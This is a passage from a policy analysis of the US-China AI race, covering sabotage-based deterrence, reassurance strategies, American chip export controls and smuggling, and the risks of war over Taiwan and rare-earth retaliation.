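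Mazarr adds that MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first, which reverses the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction, where peace held because neither side could gain by striking first.

These objections are strongest against MAIM as a policy. IAPS distinguishes the claim that states will sabotage each other's projects from the claim that they should adopt sabotage as a strategy. The first could be true even if the second is wrong. In Root's simplest model, for instance, the two countries sabotage each other without such a doctrine. Covert interference with training seems the most likely form of sabotage, because it takes few resources and the victim might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

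Mazarr's deeper disagreement with MAIM is about speed. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Factories have to produce new weapons, and scientists have to confirm discoveries, so much of the military benefit would take years to arrive. In Powell's terms, power would shift a little each year and never fast enough to justify a war. This is plausible for weapons but less certain for software, because AI might speed up its own development and cyber operations could benefit from a new model almost at once.

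### Making an attack pointless

A state can make attacks on itself less useful instead of threatening to attack first. Frelinger and Mueller take this approach in their Rideout strategy of April 2026, which draws on the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. With AI infrastructure that could survive an attack and forces ready to counter a rival's AI, the United States could tolerate being wrong about how the race would go. If it fell behind for a time, it would have less reason to panic, and a rival would gain less by striking.

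In the inequality, sturdier infrastructure lowers p for a rival considering an attack, and the counter-forces lower Δ for the United States if the rival pulls ahead. Neither measure requires trust or a treaty, and neither threatens China much. Mueller considers such measures especially attractive because hardening a data centre does not help anyone invade another country.

These protective measures still cost money. Companies build huge sites because concentration is efficient, and few would pay to duplicate or disperse them unless the government required it. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so a plan that protects data centres but not their power supply may achieve little. Mueller would also improve the ability to trace covert attacks, because threats of retaliation are not credible if the defender can't identify the attacker.

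A leader that protects its data centres also gives up one way to reassure a worried rival, which is to leave them open to attack so that the rival knows it could still stop a dangerous project. Mazarr would instead have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The two governments are at least talking about AI, which was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

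### Whether the leader can make itself trusted

Even with a commitment not to attack data centres, China would not know what the United States would do with overwhelming power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but argue that the fear of one could be enough to provoke a preventive attack. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten the survival of other countries, even if it became able to.

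Ordinary promises have two problems. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A government usually keeps its word partly because breaking it would damage its reputation, but an aggressive government might gladly accept that damage in exchange for world dominance. It would make the same promises as a peaceful government, then break them once it had the advantage. Other states could do little to punish it, so they can learn almost nothing from its promises.

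The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Chinese leaders might believe that the current American president doesn't want conquest but still worry that the next one will, or that absolute power would change either president's intentions.

The most convincing commitments, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make aggression difficult rather than just penalise it. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour, and setting internal limits on who can use the system and how. Both would be hard for outsiders to check. Some of their stronger ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

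Partial reassurance may still be enough. To fear destruction, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. If Chinese leaders thought each of these had a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, they would put the overall danger at about 12 per cent. If American restraint lowered their estimate for the third to 20 per cent, the danger would fall to 5 per cent. In the two-year example, war broke out because the rival would concede only 0.10 next year, when the declining state needed about 0.13. A penalty slightly larger than that difference would have kept the peace.

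The restraint has to last longer if the lead compounds. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. China could accept a few years of American promises if its lag stayed at several months and American military advantages faded as it caught up. If the lead kept growing, the promises would have to hold indefinitely, and each year the United States would have more to gain from breaking them.

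## What export controls restrict, and what they have done to the gap

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence and which buyers may have them. Chinese companies have continued to get American chips, some legally and some illegally. By a rough calculation, the controls will still leave China three to four and a half months further behind at the end of 2026 than it would have been with free trade in 2026.

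### How BIS decides which chips to restrict

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a company can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another format.

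The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second but calculated nearly as fast as its best chips, the A100 and H100. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for about a year.

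The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this loophole a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The density test catches small, advanced chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips must notify the government or get a licence.

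| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Just below the lower tier |
| H200 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Restricted |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density is a little below 3.2. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running trained models. The 2023 thresholds covered only arithmetic performance, so they restricted the chips China could buy for training much more than those it could buy for inference.

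### Tools, memory and chips made abroad

Restrictions on finished chips would soon achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so the October 2022 rule also required licences to supply tools to Chinese factories that make logic chips of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better. Americans also needed a licence to support those factories.

The United States can't control the supply of chipmaking equipment alone. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, puts the American share of value added in chipmaking equipment at 41 per cent, with Europe and Japan at 24 per cent each. Washington has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines their companies sell, but the allies' rules have usually been looser than its own.

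In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to the list. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence for any memory stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. The same rule allows limited exports to less advanced Chinese factories. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that this lets American companies keep serving the market for older technology.

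Most of these goods come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea and never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it. Since every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the claim covers nearly all advanced chips.

BIS can also apply the rule to particular customers by adding them to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need special licences. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. A foundry anywhere in the world then needed a BIS licence to send these companies the chips it made for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

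### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip. By then Chinese officials were discouraging their companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. It now judges them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer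 Blackwell chips do not.

An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own remote customers. China may receive at most half as many chips of each model as American customers have bought. If Americans had bought a million H200s, for example, China could receive 500,000, which would provide more than half as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

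Sales fell far short of that. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached China only in August. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) puts licensed sales in the latest quarter at $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for that quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced a halt to shipments on 17 November, which raised doubts about the future of the arrangement, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

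### The rule of November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity over a network is not exporting anything. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

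An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule's official purpose is to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

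Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre's owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

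The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, so to keep them all without licences, they would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports two large exemptions. American companies can still ship to their own sites in the five countries if they file monthly reports, and the limits on renting do not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

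The rule also tightens checks on foundries. Chinese designers could once order AI chips from TSMC through front companies, and TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country of concern.

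Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, but it would have capped chip exports to most of the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the basic allowance at 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips.

### What is in force and what Congress may add

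As of early December 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors remain barred from China in practice, because BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence. H200 exports can still be licensed case by case, but Nvidia has stopped using that route. The limits on tools and high-bandwidth memory continue, and the new rule covers rented chips. The government has also begun to treat models as exports. American Action Forum describes how, during 2026, the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their abilities in cyber operations. The restriction lasted only a short time.

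Four bills are before Congress.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require better tracking of advanced chips, and reports of suspected misuse |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking tools and press allies to adopt similar ones |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear legal authority over rented computing |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Write the limits on the most advanced chips into law |

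In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published on 5 December, McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, whatever the president wanted. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the older equipment SMIC depends on to print fine patterns. Of the proposals now under discussion, that ban would probably do the most to slow China's own chip production.

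### How restricted chips reach China

The best-documented route runs through Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. According to McGuire, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred chip sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide and four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then became its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers didn't need a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

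Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia chips kept supplying it. Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, may have been one of them. Inspur is on the Entity List, but anyone can sell chips to Aivres without a licence, because the rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

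SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of its method is to compare Taiwan's export records with China's import records (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Taiwan records a server's shipping destination, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does.

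That ratio alone is weak evidence, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. The average price jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain the jump, since the case-by-case policy applies only to shipments from the United States.

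The public figures still support only part of the estimate. Nanos and his co-authors find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that comes to 220,000 chips. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they need 330 megawatts, just over a fifth of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest may have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but it keeps much of its evidence for paying subscribers.

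If all the chips were H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1 million of them. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that China had at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents of foreign-designed chips at the end of 2025, including those sold legally. Both figures could be right if smugglers brought in a large share of the chips during 2026, as the jump in prices suggests. The mix of chips matters too, because 1.5 gigawatts of older A100s would do about half as much computing.

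Chinese companies also legally stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rule, and those stockpiles delayed much of the rule's effect until this year.

### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

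*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his prepared text, is more guarded. He believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to Megaspeed or any other customer when it thought the customer was diverting them to China. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but he has come to think that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Huang's testimony did not persuade the senators. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demands that the door to China be "slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accuses Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

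Huang had a commercial reason to deny the smuggling, which makes his admission more credible, but it shows only that smuggling happens, not how much. McGuire says the most important question of the hearings is how many chips were diverted, and that Huang could not or would not answer it. Investigators could still find out by tracing shipments through Nvidia's customers to individual data centres.

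### How much compute the controls have cost China

We can estimate how many chips China would have bought under free trade from Nvidia's past sales. In November 2023 the company said that China and the other restricted destinations had consistently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had been free to buy 20 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents in addition to the 1.1 million that its own companies are expected to make. If Nvidia could not have made any more chips, everyone else would have received a fifth fewer.

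| End of 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents | Inside China | Five US companies | Ratio | Lag by the conversion formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, with no smuggling in 2026 | 2.9 | 30 | 10 | 9.7 months |
| Controls, with 1 million smuggled in 2026 | 3.9 | 30 | 8 | 8.5 months |
| Free sales in 2026 | 7.5 | 27 | 4 | 5.3 months |

On these assumptions, the controls roughly halve China's compute at the end of the year, or cut it by more than 60 per cent if little gets through. They add three to four and a half months to China's lag. The true effect could be smaller, because Beijing might have limited purchases anyway, as it did with the H20. It could also be larger, because the table starts from a stock that three years of controls had already reduced. These estimates exclude chips rented abroad.

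China's lag of a few months does not capture the full effect of export controls, because a shortage of chips also limits how many copies of its models China can run and how many experiments it can do.

### A delay or slower growth

An export control can set China back once, or it can make China's compute grow more slowly every year. Suppose both countries triple their compute each year and a new rule halves China's stock. The ratio between them doubles and China falls between seven and eight months further behind, but after that neither the ratio nor the delay changes. If a rule instead cuts China's growth from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the ratio rises by only 20 per cent in the first year, but it doubles in almost four years and keeps rising.

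China's share of the world's compute stayed roughly the same through 2025, so the controls do not seem to have slowed its compute growth relative to everyone else's. Chinese companies made up for each restriction with something it did not cover, such as H800s, H20s or rented chips. However, China's share might have risen if trade had been free.

How the gap changes in 2026 depends largely on smuggling. In the first row of the table, the stock inside China grows 1.6-fold during the year, while that of the five American companies grows 2.2-fold. With 1 million smuggled chips, China's stock also grows 2.2-fold, so the ratio stays the same. Smugglers would have to bring in far more chips in 2027 to keep pace, because the American total grows so quickly, and the November rule makes their usual routes harder to use. Nanos and his co-authors cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop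 sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

The end of large-scale renting would be partly a one-time loss. If Chinese companies had lost all their rented chips at the end of 2025, their total would have fallen by 36 per cent, which is worth just under two months. But renting also let them share in the growth of Nvidia's output, so they would lose some future growth too. SemiAnalysis notes that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China, which is an obvious way to replace that growth.

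Controls on tools and memory affect growth most directly, because they limit how many chips China can make each year. Their effect was hard to see while China could import chips and draw on its stockpile of memory, but it should become much clearer as the imports and the stockpile shrink.

### The case that the controls work

McGuire relies mainly on his forecast that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's through 2027. He wants stricter rules and better enforcement, and he sees Megaspeed as a reason not to leave enforcement to private companies. McFaul and Bresnick at CSET reach a similar conclusion from Chinese demand, since military units would be unlikely to have kept asking for American chips if Chinese ones worked as well.

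The smuggling is some evidence that the controls constrained Chinese companies. Lenders and data-centre operators put billions of dollars into supplying those companies through Singapore, at considerable legal risk. They would have had little reason to do so if the companies could have bought enough Ascends. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia hardware after its failed training run on Ascends is further evidence.

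None of this shows that the controls could keep China behind indefinitely. American Action Forum, a think tank, compares them with the Cold War system through which Western countries limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. It recommends judging today's controls by how much they slow China, and notes that the Cold War system delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

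Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, thinks delaying China is not worth strengthening its chip industry. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) writes that five years ago Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia and wrote their software for CUDA. He argues that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, and the company's executives have acknowledged how much American policy helped it. Chinese companies now build software, networks and models around domestic chips, and the customers Nvidia loses help fund its competitor's research.

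Some of this has clearly happened. Chinese-designed chips now provide about half the compute inside China. When Washington relaxed its rules, Chinese officials and industry associations resisted a return to American suppliers, which suggests the change will be hard to reverse.

Castro gives few figures, however, and the available ones suggest that substitution will take years to make up for China's losses. Even if Huawei's AI chip production were entirely due to the controls, its 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would replace less than a fifth of the 4.6 million that China might have bought without them. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

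It is also unclear how much of the substitution the controls caused. China was subsidising its chip industry heavily long before 2022. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so the customers the controls send it can't raise its output much until SMIC and the Chinese memory makers expand. Castro's argument would be stronger if the United States restricted only finished chips, but it also restricts chipmaking tools, which holds back the industry that the chip limits encourage.

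His point about software is harder to dismiss. Once Chinese developers have moved their code to Ascend, Nvidia may not win them back even if the controls end, and other countries might adopt the Chinese system too. American chips still dominate. According to American Action Forum, Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips accounted for 96 per cent of the compute from major chip designers at the end of 2025.

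### Whether chips are the wrong target

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that policymakers still treat hardware as the bottleneck when much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, which built a competitive model at low cost, and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023, which contained a more advanced Chinese-made chip than American officials had expected. It proposes adding other controls, including limits on who can use frontier models through the cloud and at what scale.

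Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it trained on 2,048 H800s, which the October 2022 rule had failed to cover. R1 is therefore better evidence of what a skilled team can do with nearly unrestricted chips than of how it would manage without them. The Mate 60 Pro used a small phone processor, which is much easier to make than a large AI chip. Better algorithms also help the side with more compute. Still, Chatham House is right that faster software progress shortens the lag any chip ban can produce, and the small gap between the two countries' best models fits its argument.

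Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, calls the denial of chips a speed bump. His *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* distinguishes training AI models from deploying them in factories, government offices and military units. Deployment can run on weaker chips if there are enough of them, and Hsu thinks China's main constraints are now electricity, data centres and the ability to integrate AI into daily work. He explains that Beijing showed little interest in the H200 because Chinese companies prefer a worse chip they can count on. After several rounds of controls, they know that Washington can cut off supplies at any moment.

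The history of the H20 and the H200 supports Hsu's point about reliability. His list of constraints fits the evidence less well, because China has ample electricity for every chip Huawei can make, but Huawei doesn't make enough of them. Weaker chips suit deployment only if they are plentiful. Hsu would concentrate controls on very large clusters and on military and intelligence uses. The new limit on rented computing partly follows this approach, since it depends on the total compute a data centre provides to Chinese customers. However, its threshold of about 760 H100s is far stricter than anything he proposes.

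## Whether denying chips makes the rivalry more or less stable

Export controls limit how strong China can become and may also change how it behaves. The estimate that they add three to four and a half months to China's lag concerns only its strength. A control that weakens China could still make war more likely if it convinces Chinese leaders that they have to act soon.

### The arguments on each side

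One argument for denial is that a secure lead leaves time for caution. A laboratory nine months ahead of its nearest rival can spend three of them testing a model and still release it first. *Racing to the Precipice* analyzes a theoretical race in which the leader chooses more safety as its lead grows. An extra three or four months would be valuable, since by 2025 outside testers typically had a few weeks at most. But the extra time helps only if the leading companies use it for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and a shortage of chips in China does not slow them down. Unless the government requires longer testing or the companies agree on it, they will probably use up the extra months racing each other.

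Supporters also argue that a weaker rival is easier to deter. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) describes export controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, which American forces could use to protect themselves against Chinese AI surveillance and to experiment with AI of their own. Bresnick accepts that some of what the PLA wants, especially computer vision, doesn't need advanced chips, and that smuggling will continue.

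The weakness of this argument is that denying chips reduces China's future strength far more than its present strength, because a chip sold today may take months to improve a model and years to change how an army fights. Reducing present strength more than future strength would be better for deterrence, since a state that is strong now and expects to decline has a motive for preventive war. That motive is weak, though, if compute adds little to military power.

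Critics reply that denying China chips signals a wish to contain it. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford thesis, contrasts American officials' account of the October 2022 controls with how others saw them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the measures were aimed at China's military capacity, not at decoupling the two economies. A semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war.

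This criticism assumes that looser controls would reassure Beijing, which Bresnick doubts. China's leaders identified chips as a strategic vulnerability more than a decade ago, and a pause in the controls would not change their plans. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives each side some support. He expects rivals to believe actions over words when the two conflict, so a government that restricts chips while claiming goodwill will persuade few people. But he warns that restraint may do little to change a bad reputation.

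Critics also argue that denying China chips gives it a reason to act before it falls further behind, and removes the trade that made war costly. Both dangers would be greatest in a dispute over Taiwan.

### Taiwan: shield or target

Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Many people have thought that its chip factories act as a "silicon shield", because China also needs the chips and would hesitate to disrupt production. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls weaken this protection. China now gets few of the best chips, so it would lose less if the factories stopped, while the United States would lose the source of its lead. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, an attack could bring them both unification and a more equal AI race.

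China would be most tempted to cut off Taiwan's chip supply in the next few years. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2025, but at the time it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become much less dependent on Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, China would gain less by cutting off the supply. Xi Jinping has also ordered the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan.

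Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, disagree that the factories are worth attacking. They point out that TSMC needs American design software, Japanese chemicals, and ASML's machines, which depend on German lasers and optics. If any of these suppliers stopped cooperating, a conqueror would own factories that could not make advanced chips. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the best machines remotely.

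Pham and Scholten's argument explains well why China would not seize Taiwan's chip factories to use them, but it explains much less well why China would not stop them to deprive the United States of chips. China could stop them with a blockade or a few missiles, even if it never made a chip in Taiwan. Pham and Scholten concede that interdependence deters a blockade less than it deters an invasion.

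Stopping new chips from reaching the United States would shrink its lead over China, but China would still need years to catch up. By the earlier estimate, which assumes no smuggling, the five largest American owners will have about 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, against 2.9 million inside China, a ratio of about 10. If China adds another 1.1 million in 2027 and the American total doubles, the ratio rises to 15. If the Americans get no new chips that year, it falls to 7.5. Even if the American total stayed at 30 million and Huawei's output grew as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario implies, China would not reach that number until about the end of 2030. The United States is very unlikely to go that long without new chips, since it has factories of its own and could buy from South Korea.

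An attack could therefore halve the lead America would otherwise have over China in a year's time, but it would not put China ahead. Leaders would start a war for that only if they expected those particular years to decide the AI race. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves call Taiwan a fundamentally political issue for Beijing. The reasons for restraint they mention are China's fragile economy, doubts about the PLA's readiness and the possibility that Chinese leaders think AGI is overhyped. Export controls probably increase the risk of war over Taiwan a little, and they would increase it much more if Beijing's view of AGI changed.

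Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that moving chip factories to the United States reduces what China could gain by attacking Taiwan. But Pham and Scholten fear that the United States would be less willing to defend the island if it had its own supply of chips. They welcome a TSMC plant in Arizona as a hedge but oppose copying the whole supply chain there.

Pham and Scholten also think broad export controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and so reduce what it would lose in a war. On this view, controls trade future safety for present safety. Pham and Scholten assume the risk of war over Taiwan is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades, so they value preserving China's dependence more than a temporary lead. They admit that someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years might prefer the lead.

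### The oil embargo of 1941

In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and American oil sales to Japan stopped. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from America, and its navy had reserves for perhaps two years. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

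This case fits the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory, which Pham and Scholten summarise as the claim that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Japan still depended on foreign oil in the autumn of 1941, but once the oil had stopped, that dependence no longer gave it a reason for restraint. Chinese leaders have also seen a supplier cut them off in stages, and their companies stockpiled foreign memory chips much as Japan stockpiled oil. In both cases, Washington restricted an input that its rival could not quickly make for itself.

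The comparison with the oil embargo on Japan fails because chips keep working after the supply stops. Japan's navy burned its oil, so every month of waiting brought it closer to having a fleet that could not sail. The compute inside China would grow about 1.6-fold in 2026 even without smuggling. China is falling behind a faster rival, but that is much less frightening than running out of compute.

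Japan could also hope to seize the oil it needed, because whoever holds an oil field can pump the oil. Pham and Scholten contrast this with chips, whose production depends on suppliers in many countries. Japan's enemy also did not yet have nuclear weapons.

The chip controls look worse in one respect, because Washington has never said what China would have to do to have them lifted. In November 1941, by contrast, the United States told Japan what it wanted, including a withdrawal from China and Indochina. Tokyo found the terms unacceptable, but they described a way out. Pham and Scholten recommend narrower controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, which would show that the United States does not intend to contain China permanently.

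### Rare earths and the truce

Unlike Japan in 1941, China can respond with export controls of its own. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed licences to sell seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for missiles and electric vehicles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

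The contest escalated that autumn. On 29 September 2025, the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contained them. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reports that China's controls covered any item in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over chips made abroad.

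On 30 October, a month after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Washington announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. In return, China suspended its October controls for the same period (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Bresnick thinks the rare-earth controls frightened the Trump administration into a softer technology policy in general. In December, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, though Nvidia's own lobbying may have influenced that decision as much as China's controls did.

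Both sides kept some leverage. China kept the licences it had introduced in April and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, its ban on selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Squire Patton Boggs expected the suspended Affiliates Rule to remain useful to Washington in negotiations. The two governments extended the truce when its one-year term ended in November 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China's October controls could now return on 10 January 2027.

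The latest American restriction, a rule on rented computing, is a small test of how China responds to denial. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Five days later, China extended a separate suspension of its controls on gallium, germanium and other minerals until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China could have withdrawn this concession instead. However, two weeks is too short a time to rule out retaliation, and China will have an early opportunity to retaliate at the January deadlines.

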